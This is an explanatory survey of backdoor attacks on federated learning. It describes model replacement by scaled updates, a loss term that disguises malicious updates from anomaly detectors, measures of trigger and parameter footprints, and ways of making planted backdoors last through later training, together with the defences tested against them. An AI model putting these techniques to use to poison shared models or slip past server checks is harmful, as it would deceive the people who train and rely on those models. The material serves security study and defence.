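# Stealth and Persistence in Backdoor Attacks on Aggregated Models

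## How an aggregated model is trained and how a backdoor gets into it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server averages these changes into the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google with phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are good training data that people would rather not upload. Google later used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, Gboard, and Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals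 have also used it to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors.

The server does not observe clients' training, so an attacker who controls a client can send back a change that plants a backdoor in the shared model. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only on inputs with some chosen feature. It is of little use if somebody notices it or later training removes it. Stealth is how hard the backdoor is to notice, and persistence is its survival after the attacker stops contributing.

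### A round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current shared model. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for a few passes. Its update is the trained weights minus the weights it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model, and begins the next round with the result. One Japanese-language model for Gboard went through 3,000 rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million different phones in total.

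If w stands for the weights of the shared model and Δ₁ to Δₘ for the updates of the m clients in a round, the averaging rule is

new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

McMahan and colleagues' original rule gives more weight to clients with more data. Much of the security research uses equal weights instead, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences.

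McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two neural networks produces a usable model. They used pairs of digit-recognising networks, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was useless when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated learning always gives clients the same starting weights, so the shared model learns things that only some of the clients have seen, which is the purpose of the method and also what an attacker relies on.

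Clients' data differ, often greatly. One person's phone holds that person's photos and turns of phrase, which are a poor sample of everyone's. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that they are not "independent and identically distributed". If the data were IID, a model's error on one client's data would, on average, equal its error on all clients' data. With non-IID data, the two errors can be arbitrarily far apart. Honest updates then point in different directions, so an unusual update is weak evidence of bad intent. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), lists non-IID data among the reasons why poisoning is easier in federated learning and why standard defences do worse there.

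### What the server can see

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model that has, for every word in its vocabulary, at least one weight that changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can list the user's recent words. But the server doesn't need to read individual updates, because the averaging rule uses only their sum.

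Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In its simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ann's update is 3, Ben's is 5, and their secret number is 40. Ann sends 43 and Ben sends −35. The server learns nothing useful from either number alone, but they add up to 8, the correct total. The full protocol does this for vectors with millions of entries, using wrap-around arithmetic that makes each masked value look uniformly random. It can still recover the sum if up to a third of the phones drop out partway. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has used a later protocol derived from this one to train Gboard models.

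The masks used in secure aggregation hide malicious updates just as well as honest ones. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states explicitly that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does not stop a client from submitting an adversarial update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by requiring each client to prove that the size of its hidden update is within an agreed bound. The server can check the proof without seeing the update, but the proof does not show what the model would learn from it.

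### Backdoors, triggers and how to score them

A trigger is the input feature that activates a backdoor. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) distinguish artificial triggers from natural ones, which researchers usually call semantic. The attacker adds an artificial trigger to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of a photograph or a sticker that makes a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A natural trigger is already in the input, such as a car of an unusual colour or the opening words of a certain sentence. An artificial trigger requires the attacker to tamper with the input when the model is in use, whereas with a natural trigger an ordinary user can activate the backdoor unknowingly.

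Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to keep unchanged because a sudden drop would raise suspicion. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a critical review of backdoor attacks by several cooperating clients, count only inputs whose true label differs from that output. If the chosen output is "bird", they exclude triggered pictures of actual birds, since a model without a backdoor could also label those "bird".

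### One update among a hundred

Averaging is itself a partial defence, as a simple example shows. In this example, the length of an update is the distance it would move the model if the server applied it alone. Every update has a weight of 1/100, and honest updates are about 1 unit long. The attacker has trained a backdoored model that is also 1 unit away from the shared model.

If the attacker submits that difference unscaled, averaging shrinks it to 0.01 units. It moves the shared model a hundredth of the way towards the backdoored version, while the honest updates move the model in other directions. To cover the whole distance in one round, the attacker has to submit an update 100 units long, since 100 × 1/100 = 1. Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel one another, so this larger update brings the shared model very near the attacker's version.

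A server that can measure the length of each update would immediately spot one of length 100 among others of length 1. An attacker with five clients in the same round could split the scaling among them, but each would still send an update 20 times the normal length. Larger rounds are harder for the attacker because they require more scaling. With Gboard's 6,500 phones, weighted equally, a single client would have to scale its update by a factor of 6,500.

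### The 2018 attack

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) based an attack on this arithmetic and named it model replacement. Their attacker controls everything on one or a few compromised clients, including the weights they send, but nothing on the server or other devices. For comparison, they also ran ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a client's training examples and submits the resulting update without scaling it up.

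They tried both on two tasks. The first was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which they spread unevenly over 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round. The triggers were natural ones (green cars, cars with racing stripes, cars in front of a striped wall), and the backdoored model was meant to label these cars as birds. The second task was next-word prediction on a month of Reddit posts, with each of about 83,000 users as a client and 100 of them taking part in each round. The backdoor completed a chosen opening with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In both tasks, the server weighted each update by 1/100, as in the calculation above.

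A single malicious update in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning under the same conditions did not plant a backdoor. The image result rests on a rather thin test, since the researchers held back only three photographs per trigger and made 1,000 rotated and cropped variants of them. They also arranged the data so that no honest client had a picture with the trigger. They report that the attack still works when honest clients have similar pictures, but the backdoor fades sooner.

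Model replacement also succeeded with an artificial trigger, a pixel pattern. The score for data poisoning stayed at 10 percent, which amounts to no success because a tenth of the test pictures really were birds. The figure would have been close to zero under the definition that Lian and colleagues use.

Later work most often repeats the paper's comparison for attackers who control the same clients over many rounds. In word prediction, 8 compromised participants out of 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50 percent, while data poisoning needed 400. The figure of 400 comes from the paper's introduction, but its results section puts data poisoning at 2.5 percent of participants, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many participants. On the image task, an attacker with 1 percent of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with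 20 percent.

In Google's newer Gboard system, which Daly and colleagues described in 2026, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and protected server hardware does all the training. The paper does not discuss backdoors, but a compromised phone in such a system has no update to enlarge, which ought to leave the attacker with only data poisoning, a much weaker method.

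What about the conspicuous size of the update? Bagdasaryan and colleagues had two answers. One was that secure aggregation prevents the server from looking. That was true of the protocols of the time, and it is less true now that systems like Armadillo can enforce a limit on length. The other answer was meant for a server that could look. They added a penalty for looking anomalous to the objective that the attacker's training minimises:

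loss = α × (classification error) + (1 − α) × (anomaly score)

The classification error covers both ordinary and triggered examples, so the model learns its main task and the backdoor together. The anomaly score stands for whatever the server's detector measures, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The method assumes that the attacker knows the detector, which is a pessimistic but conventional assumption in security research. Models trained this way kept a high attack success rate and had lower anomaly scores than models that were only scaled to a permitted size.

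Disguising the updates made the attack less effective, though. In one test, the attacker controlled 5 of the 100 clients in a round and kept each update within the range of honest ones. The attack succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent without the disguise. The choice of backdoor also affected the length of the required update, which rose from about 53 to about 90 when the target word was the rare "palatable" instead of "delicious".

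Non-IID data helped the attacker here. In 100 rounds without any attack, starting from an image model with 91 percent accuracy, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. A server that discarded every such update would be discarding honest people's data, especially data from unusual users, which is much of the reason for training on phones.

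The study also aimed to keep the backdoor in the model for as many later rounds as possible, since an attacker may be selected for only one round. By the study's definition, though, an attack succeeds if the backdoor works well for even a single round. In the tests, backdoors weakened gradually as honest clients continued training. The striped-wall backdoor lasted better than the green-car one, and even a fairly poor word-prediction backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Over a training run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after the first thousand tended to last a long time.

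Stealth and persistence thus entered the field in the same paper, but an attack can do well on one and badly on the other. Stealth concerns what an inspector sees, which depends on whether the inspector may look at single updates, only their sum, or the finished model. Persistence concerns how much of the backdoor survives later training, and it must be measured from the last malicious update. Lian and colleagues call success measured while the attacker is still contributing "exposure, not persistence". Of the sixteen attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compare in their survey, eight take stealth into account, three extend the backdoor's life, and two do both.

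## What stealth means: what is hidden, and from whom

In papers on backdoors, "stealthy" can mean that the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs has not fallen, that the trigger is inconspicuous, that the malicious update resembles honest ones, that triggered inputs produce unremarkable activations inside the model, or that no part of the network stands out. Different parties can check each of these. In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data and the clients never see one another's updates, so an attack hidden from one party can be obvious to another.

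### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Nguyen and colleagues use the weakest definition of stealth, which requires only that clean accuracy stay the same. Anyone with the model and some labelled test data can check this, but doing so catches very few attacks. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, planted ten kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 none of the models scored more than 1.3 percentage points below the clean model's 94.7 percent. Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, instead count unchanged accuracy as part of an attack's effectiveness, because people may stop using a model that has become inaccurate, and this classification seems better.

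A defence called BaFFLe uses a finer check that compares errors class by class. Selected clients test each new shared model on their own data and report whether its errors in any class look unusual, and the server can then reject the model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this requires data that activate the backdoor. Honest clients cannot reliably supply such data because only the attacker knows the trigger, as *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) points out. The attack in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) exploits this gap with inputs that look easy to classify but are too rare to appear in most training or test data.

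### The trigger

Someone curating a training set may notice pictures with odd stickers and wrong labels, but in federated learning the poisoned pictures stay on the attacker's device. An inconspicuous trigger therefore matters mainly once the model is in use, when an operator or an automatic filter can see the inputs. The STRIP filter blends each incoming picture with several clean ones. It can detect a strong trigger because the model's prediction stays the same across the blends, whereas predictions for an ordinary picture vary.

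Trigger reconstruction needs no triggered input. For each class, Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, it is probably the backdoor's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger. The inspector needs the model's weights and some clean pictures, but a federated server may not have such pictures. Xu and Koffas (2025) note in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that such methods do well against fixed patches but may fail against WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. A natural trigger, such as the colour of a car, is not a patch either, so these methods may also miss it.

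A trigger's size depends on how it is measured. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pictures, the patch used by BadNets, an early attack, changed the picture less overall than Blend, which mixes in a faint second image (2.84 against 4.92 by Euclidean distance). But the patch changed its most affected pixel by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.19 for Blend. Some triggers are also stronger in use than in training. The largest change Narcissus, another attack, made to any pixel was three times as great in the test pictures as in the poisoned training pictures. Nobody else sees a federated attacker's training pictures, so only the trigger's visibility in the test pictures matters.

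### The update

Only the server can compare individual updates, and it needs no client data to do so. Most methods look for outliers. Krum, an early example that Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, describes along with seven other rules, gives each update a score:

score of an update = sum of its squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Here m is the number of updates in the round and f is the number of attackers the server expects. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score, which is the one closest to its neighbors. The rule requires at least 2f + 3 clients, so a group of four hospitals cannot use it against even one attacker.

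According to *Fairis* (2026), Krum and similar rules assume that malicious updates are unusually large or unusually far from honest ones. FoolsGold instead looks for updates that are too similar, since malicious clients with a shared goal may send near copies. It could therefore flag an attacker's five clients even if each update is a normal distance from the average. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction. The detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) calculates 28 features of each update, so an update can look unusual in many more ways.

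Papers also differ in what they assume the server knows and can do. Li and colleagues distinguish a regular defender, who has only the shared model, the updates and the aggregation process, from a powerful one, who also has extra training data or access to the training of some trusted clients. *Coward* (2025) assumes the server has unrelated data of its own and can alter the shared model in any way. An attack that evades a regular defender may not evade the other two.

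### Inside the model

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an output. A backdoored model often gives triggered inputs different features from those of genuine members of the target class. Activation clustering tests for this by collecting the features of all training examples with one label. If they form two groups, one group is probably poisoned. The inspector needs access to the poisoned examples, but in federated learning they stay with the attacker. FLARE, a federated method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, instead compares features from the second-to-last layer of the clients' models and gives less weight to models that differ from the majority.

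Neuron analysis looks for individual units in the network that carry the backdoor. One measure, trigger-activated change, records how strongly a unit reacts to the trigger:

change in unit k = average over clean inputs x of ‖output of k for x with the trigger − output of k for x‖

Xu and Koffas point out that a defender cannot use this measure in practice, because it requires the trigger. Another measure uses only the weights and gives an upper limit on how strongly a unit can respond to any change in its input. Every client in a federated system could calculate this second measure, because every client receives the shared model.

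### Latent stealth and footprints

Tajalli and colleagues distinguish latent stealth from footprints. Latent stealth is how hard it is to tell a backdoored system from a clean one under every relevant inspection. It is an ideal that nobody can observe, because no finite set of tests covers every possible inspection. A footprint is a measurable difference, and the study measures footprints in inputs, features and parameters.

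A small footprint therefore means only that one measurement found little, while a large one means there is something to find, though a real defender might still miss it. Every measure in the study except the upper limit calculated from the weights requires clean data together with either the trigger or the poisoned examples. Researchers who planted the backdoor can see traces that would be missed by a defender who does not know whether one exists.

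### Ten attacks measured in three places

The study covered ten attacks, four sets of photographs and three network architectures. For the main comparison the researchers used one architecture, ResNet18, and 76 combinations of attack, dataset and share of poisoned data. They ranked the footprints within each dataset on a scale from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and averaged them for each attack:

| Attack | Trigger | Inputs | Features | Parameters |
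|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | faint second image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | coarser colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | faint second image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimised noise | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | optimised noise | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
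| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A different attack has the smallest footprint in each column, and no attack is among the stealthiest in all three. BppAttack is the hardest to see in an image but among the easiest to see in the parameters. The input measures mostly ranked the attacks similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.66. The correlation was −0.11 between input and feature measures and −0.24 between input and parameter measures, so less visible triggers went with slightly larger traces in the parameters, if anything. Xu and Koffas plausibly conjecture that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs more influential features inside the network to change its output.

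Even within one column, the result depends on the measure. DFBA edits a finished model so that a single unit in each layer carries the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, its trigger-activated change was 413, while no other attack exceeded 15. But several ordinary attacks left larger traces than DFBA did on a measure that averages over all units in one layer.

The models in this study were not federated, so it has no column for updates, where a server would look first. The parameter measures also suit only convolutional networks, and two of them varied by about 17 percent when the researchers retrained the same models from different random starting points. The exact figures may not carry over to federated learning, but the mismatch between the columns probably will, since a federated model is also a set of weights that processes inputs.

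### What the parameters gave away

Xu and Koffas had already reported a similar mismatch in 2025, after testing 12 attacks against 17 defences. Five of the defences check models for backdoors, two check inputs, and one intervenes during training. The other nine alter the model to try to remove any backdoor. Four of them prune suspicious units and five fine-tune the whole network.

For every attack on CIFAR-10, at least one of the nine defenses brought the success rate below 60 percent, the level below which the study counts an attack as failed. The most effective defense, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM that shrinks unusually large weights, left no attack above 24 percent. Better-hidden triggers often did worse than cruder ones. After pruning, WaNet and BppAttack had average success rates of 3 and 7 percent, compared with 34 and 40 percent for the cruder BadNets and Blend.

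To find out why, the researchers measured how strongly each unit reacted to the trigger. In the backdoored models, a few units reacted far more than the rest. Removing them disabled the backdoor in all ten attacks on which the researchers tried it, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high. Attacks hidden in the inputs or the features were thus concentrated in a few removable units.

The evidence is weaker on a harder task. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the researchers tried only three of the nine defences, and one attack, AdvDoor, kept a success rate above 60 percent against all three. FT-SAM, which was very effective on CIFAR-10, left that rate at 99 percent. It also matters whether an inspector has the trigger when looking for telltale units. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, the highest value of the measure that needs only weights was 6.1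 in a clean model and 6.3 in one of the two models with WaNet, a difference that would help an inspector little.

Xu and Koffas also built an attack, Grond, that counters neuron analysis by spreading the backdoor over many units. It assumes an attacker who controls all of training, which a federated client does not. On CIFAR-10, its average success rate stayed above 90 percent after both pruning and fine-tuning, and none of the five model detectors flagged more than 5 of 20 backdoored models. They present it as stealthy in inputs, features and parameters. The 2026 study, which shares two authors with their paper, also finds it stealthy in parameters but ranks it in the middle of the attacks compared for inputs. On CIFAR-10, Grond's values on the weights-only measure did not exceed 3.6, well below the clean model's 6.1. The study treats lower values as stealthier, but an inspector who knew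 what clean models look like might find such a low value odd.

### A backdoor that barely works

When the researchers tested BppAttack on Imagenette, one of the datasets, the trigger changed the most reactive unit by 0.4 with few poisoned examples and by 59 with more. The change was small with few examples because the model had hardly any backdoor, and the attack success rate was only 1 percent.

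Adap-Patch, the quietest attack in feature space, is a less clear case. It reached a success rate of 60 percent in only two of its eight configurations. Tajalli and colleagues checked whether such failures had distorted their results by excluding configurations below 60 percent, then those below 80 percent. The same attacks were quietest each time, although at the stricter threshold Adap-Patch's place depended on a single model. That model had a far smaller footprint than BadNets on one of the two main feature measures, but on the other it was about level with one of the two BadNets models.

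A backdoor attack may go undetected because it failed. This is a common problem in federated learning, where averaging can dilute a malicious update until the shared model has no detectable trace of it and no working backdoor. A claim of stealth is therefore meaningful only if the researchers report the attack success rate of the same model they inspected.

### Hidden updates and an open model

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so even a crude attack can be stealthy at the update level. Detectors that compare individual updates, such as Krum and FoolsGold, cannot be used. Nguyen and colleagues compare 16 federated defences and list 14 as needing individual updates. They include BaFFLe in the 14 but also describe it as compatible with secure aggregation. The second description fits better, because BaFFLe's clients test only the shared model.

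The server and the clients all receive the shared model, so they can still inspect it by trying to reconstruct a trigger or looking for oversensitive units. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a method for a server without data. Clients report which units stay inactive on their own inputs, and the server prunes units that the reports single out, because a unit that is inactive on ordinary inputs may respond only to a trigger.

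Secure aggregation thus shifts the attacker's risk of detection from the update to the finished model. It still harms the defender, because finding a backdoor in the shared model does not reveal which client planted it. The backdoor may also be found late. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* argues that if a backdoor is discovered only after training has ended, all the earlier training is wasted, and it favours checks during training.

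### An honest client with unusual data

Suppose most honest updates are about 1 unit from the average, the attacker's update is 1.5 units away, and an honest hospital with unusual patients sends one that is 1.8 units away. Any distance cut-off that rejects the attacker's update also rejects the hospital's. Whether an update is stealthy therefore depends partly on the other clients, and the same malicious update would stand out if all clients had similar data.

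Malkani measured how much influence a hospital with atypical updates keeps when there is no attacker. Four hospitals trained a model of heart disease, and the server used rules designed to withstand one malicious participant. The Swiss hospital, with only 30 patients in its training data, sent the updates furthest from the others, and four rules that ignore hospital size gave it between 49 and 66 percent of an equal share of influence. In a network of six skin-image centres, the largest centre held more than half of all the images but sent atypical updates, and two of the same rules cut its influence to less than half of an equal share, so size was not the reason for the Swiss hospital's reduced influence.

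Filtering updates by length is no more reliable than filtering them by distance. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of federated learning in which clients whom the model serves badly deliberately send enlarged updates so that it improves for them. A length filter rejected 22 to 36 percent of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, and up to 92 percent under the least favourable attack. It caught only 61 to 69 percent of the malicious updates. The researchers' own method uses a small set of trusted examples to check whether an update could have come from some plausible mix of classes. It rejected fewer than 10 percent of the updates from the same honest group and at least 85 percent of the malicious ones. It cannot detect a malicious update that fits such a mix and has a plausible size. The attacks in this study aimed to ruin the model's accuracy, not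 to plant a backdoor. A backdoor usually requires a less drastic change and should be harder to detect.

A server could set a strict cut-off and accept the false alarms. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that an honest client flagged by mistake can lose its reputation, its place in later training and any payment for taking part. How many false alarms a server tolerates is a policy choice, so a change in policy can expose a backdoor that was previously hidden.

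### Does evading defences show stealth?

Many papers support a claim of stealth with a list of defences that the attack got past. This is reasonable because defences are inspections that somebody might run, whereas most footprint measures require information that no defender has. An attacker also needs to escape only the tests in use, not every possible test. Defence results are also related to footprints. Tajalli and colleagues compared their measurements with the results of ten defences and found that the results of defences designed to examine inputs tended to follow the footprints in inputs, and likewise for features and parameters.

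One objection to judging stealth by the defences an attack evades is that the result depends on which defences are tested. In Xu and Koffas's tests, Adap-Blend kept a success rate of at least 67 percent against three of the four pruning defences, but the fourth reduced it to 2 percent. A paper that tested only the first three could have called the attack robust to pruning. Some detectors are also too unreliable for evading them to be good evidence of stealth. Unicorn, one of the five that failed to detect Grond, tends to report a backdoor in every class, even for models trained only on clean data.

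Li and colleagues distinguish the resemblance between malicious and honest updates, which they call "attack imperceptibility", from the ability to get past defences, which they call "defense resilience". They assess the 2018 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues as imperceptible but not resilient, and Neurotoxin, an attack designed for persistence, as able to withstand two defences but not imperceptible.

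Evading defences is best treated as evidence about those particular defences, at the settings the researchers used. This evidence is stronger if the defences check different places and if their operators could adapt them to the attack. A single detection counts for more than a single escape, because it proves that the attack left a detectable trace. Many lists of evaded defences also mix inspection with removal. Removal defences such as pruning and fine-tuning alter the model whether or not anybody suspects a backdoor, so surviving them is closer to persistence than to stealth.

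## What persistence means and why backdoors fade

"Persistent", like "stealthy", is used loosely. It can mean that a backdoor survives further ordinary training, that it survives a defender's attempt to remove it, or that it still works after the model is adapted to another task. A backdoor can be persistent in one of these senses but not in the others. Its reported lifetime also depends on how researchers measure it, because two common methods can give answers several rounds apart for the same results.

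### What a backdoor may have to survive

A backdoor must first survive the averaging in the round when the attacker submits it. If averaging dilutes the malicious update too much, the backdoor never enters the shared model and has no lifetime to measure. Surviving this step depends mostly on the strength of the update, but strength does not guarantee that the backdoor will last. Likewise, a method that makes backdoors last longer does not necessarily get them into the model. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) make backdoors last longer by avoiding the weights that honest clients change most, but they caution that this may not help where an ordinary attack cannot plant a backdoor for even one round.

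Only honest clients take part in the later rounds. In federated learning, persistence usually means that the backdoor survives these rounds, and some papers, including *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), call this durability. The honest clients do not know about the backdoor or try to remove it, but their training can still destroy it quickly. In a word-prediction test by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary attack's success rate fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24.

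A defender may also try to remove the backdoor deliberately. One way is to fine-tune the finished model on clean data, which resembles a few more honest rounds, except that the defender chooses the data, the step size and when to stop. The defender can also prune suspicious units, which honest clients never do, so pruning may remove a backdoor that has survived a hundred honest rounds.

Finally, somebody may adapt the model to a new task. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from removal in *BadCLIP++*, in a non-federated setting. The attacker poisons the training of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so that pictures with a trigger match captions about bananas. To test removal, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on clean data. To test adaptation, they froze the model and trained a new classifier on its features. The table gives attack success rates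 in percent on ImageNet. BadCLIP is an earlier attack from the same line of work.

| Attack | Before | After clean fine-tuning | With a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| Blend | 99.6 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 76.0 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.99 | 87.4 |

BadNets and Blend kept more than half their success after fine-tuning changed the model's weights, but lost nearly all of it with the new classifier, even though the weights stayed the same. The backdoor worked by making triggered pictures match certain captions, which the new classifier did not use. BadCLIP++ did much better, although on CIFAR-10, with a different target class, its success rate with a new classifier was only 47.8 percent. A model's next owner could therefore disable a backdoor without changing the weights that carry it.

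### Putting the backdoor back

An attacker who still controls some clients can keep replanting a backdoor that does not last. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, that the server picks 10 clients at random in each round, and that a single malicious update restores the backdoor for 11 rounds, including the current one. At least one malicious client takes part in about one round in ten. The backdoor then works in about 67 percent of rounds while the attacker controls those clients, and disappears within 11 rounds once the attacker loses them.

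A graph of that attack over a thousand rounds would show a backdoor that is usually present, which could be mistaken for persistence. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish continuous attacks, in which malicious clients contribute during all or part of training, from single-shot attacks, in which the server selects them in only one round. Researchers can use a continuous attack to test persistence only if they keep measuring after it stops.

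*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the single-shot design in which each malicious client submits one update. Liu and colleagues objected that earlier multi-round tests gave malicious clients priority in selection, whereas real servers choose participants at random and attackers cannot change that. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, let the attacker take part in a fixed number of rounds, at least 40, and then withdraw. They chose 40 because the ordinary attack needed that many rounds to reach 100 percent success on all its triggers.

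Expelling the malicious clients stops them from reinserting a backdoor, but it does not remove one that persists without them. Reinsertion also exposes the attacker to inspection every time a malicious client sends an update, whereas an attacker whose backdoor lasts for 100 rounds may have to risk inspection only once in that time.

### How long did it last?

The usual measure is the lifespan, the number of rounds for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold after the attacker's last contribution. Zhang and colleagues introduced it as a way to compare attacks and set the threshold at 50 percent. Their definition in words gives the lifespan as the number of the first round in which the success rate drops below the threshold. Their formula gives something else:

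lifespan = the largest t for which the success rate in round t is above the threshold

That is the last round above the threshold. Here is a made-up series in which the success rate dips and recovers, with round 1 as the first round without the attacker:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 96 | 88 | 71 | 46 | 58 | 63 | 52 | 41 | 33 | 27 | 24 | 24 |

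With a threshold of 50 percent, the series first falls below the threshold in round 4 and is last above it in round 7, so the definition in words gives a lifespan of 4 and the formula gives 7. With a threshold of 40 percent, which the series crosses only once, they give 9 and 8. The definitions differ by just one round when a curve falls without recovering, but the formula can add several rounds to an attack's lifespan when the curve recovers.

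Dips and recoveries are expected. The server picks different clients in each round, and one group's updates may partly undo the previous group's. The test set adds noise too. If researchers test 100 triggered inputs and the true success rate is 50 percent, chance alone will often move the result by 5 points in either direction, enough to move the curve back and forth across the threshold.

Another useful measure for such curves is the time to stay below a threshold, which is the first round after which the success rate never again rises above it. In the example, this is round 8 for a threshold of 50 percent. A defender deciding when to release a model should care more about this number than about the first dip, because the success rate can rise again after the dip. In the example, a model released in round 4 would have been safer than one released in round 6. The measure covers only the rounds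 that the researchers tested, so the success rate could still rise above the threshold later.

The time to settle is the first round from which the success rate stays close to its final level. If "close" means within 3 points of 24 percent, the example settles in round 10. This measure needs no threshold for success, but it doesn't show whether the final level is harmless. A backdoor that settles at 24 percent still works on about a quarter of triggered inputs, and one that settles at 95 percent has a short settling time even though it has hardly faded.

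Liu and colleagues use a simpler measure, the attack success rate t rounds after the attack is complete. It is easy to compare across attacks if they are all measured at the same t. In the made-up series, the rate is 46 percent at t = 4 and 63 percent at t = 6, so a single value can mislead, and reporting several would be better.

All of these measures depend on both how strong a backdoor was at the start and how slowly it fades. If two backdoors each lose 5 points a round, one that starts at 100 percent takes 10 rounds to reach 50 percent and one that starts at 60 percent takes 2. The amount of training in a round also varies between experiments. A round may involve 10 clients or 6,500, each making one pass through its data or several. Lifespans can therefore be compared within an experiment but seldom between experiments. The whole curve, with the starting level and the length of the test,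 is more informative than any one number taken from it.

### One weight

Honest clients can erase a backdoor without knowing it exists. Liu and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill when it trains on something else. The network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training for one purpose can make them worse for another.

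Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose the attacker's model differs from the shared model in a single weight, which has to be positive for the backdoor to work. The attacker sets the weight and leaves. If the weight also matters to the honest clients' task, their training may push it down and erase the backdoor in any later round, so the chance of survival falls with each round. If the chance of erasure is 10 percent a round, the backdoor survives one round with a probability of 0.9, and 11 rounds with a probability of 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent.

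A real backdoor involves many weights, so it usually weakens gradually. It should still fade fastest when it relies on weights that honest clients often change. If honest training never changed a weight, the attacker's value would stay there indefinitely.

This has some indirect support from research on how to remove one client's influence from a shared model, for example after a privacy request. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored each of the departing client's examples by how much more likely the model was to classify it correctly after training with that client's data than without it. A high score means the model memorised the example and could not have learned to classify it from other clients' data. Their evidence suggests that the memorised information lies mostly in weights that the remaining clients' training changes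 little.

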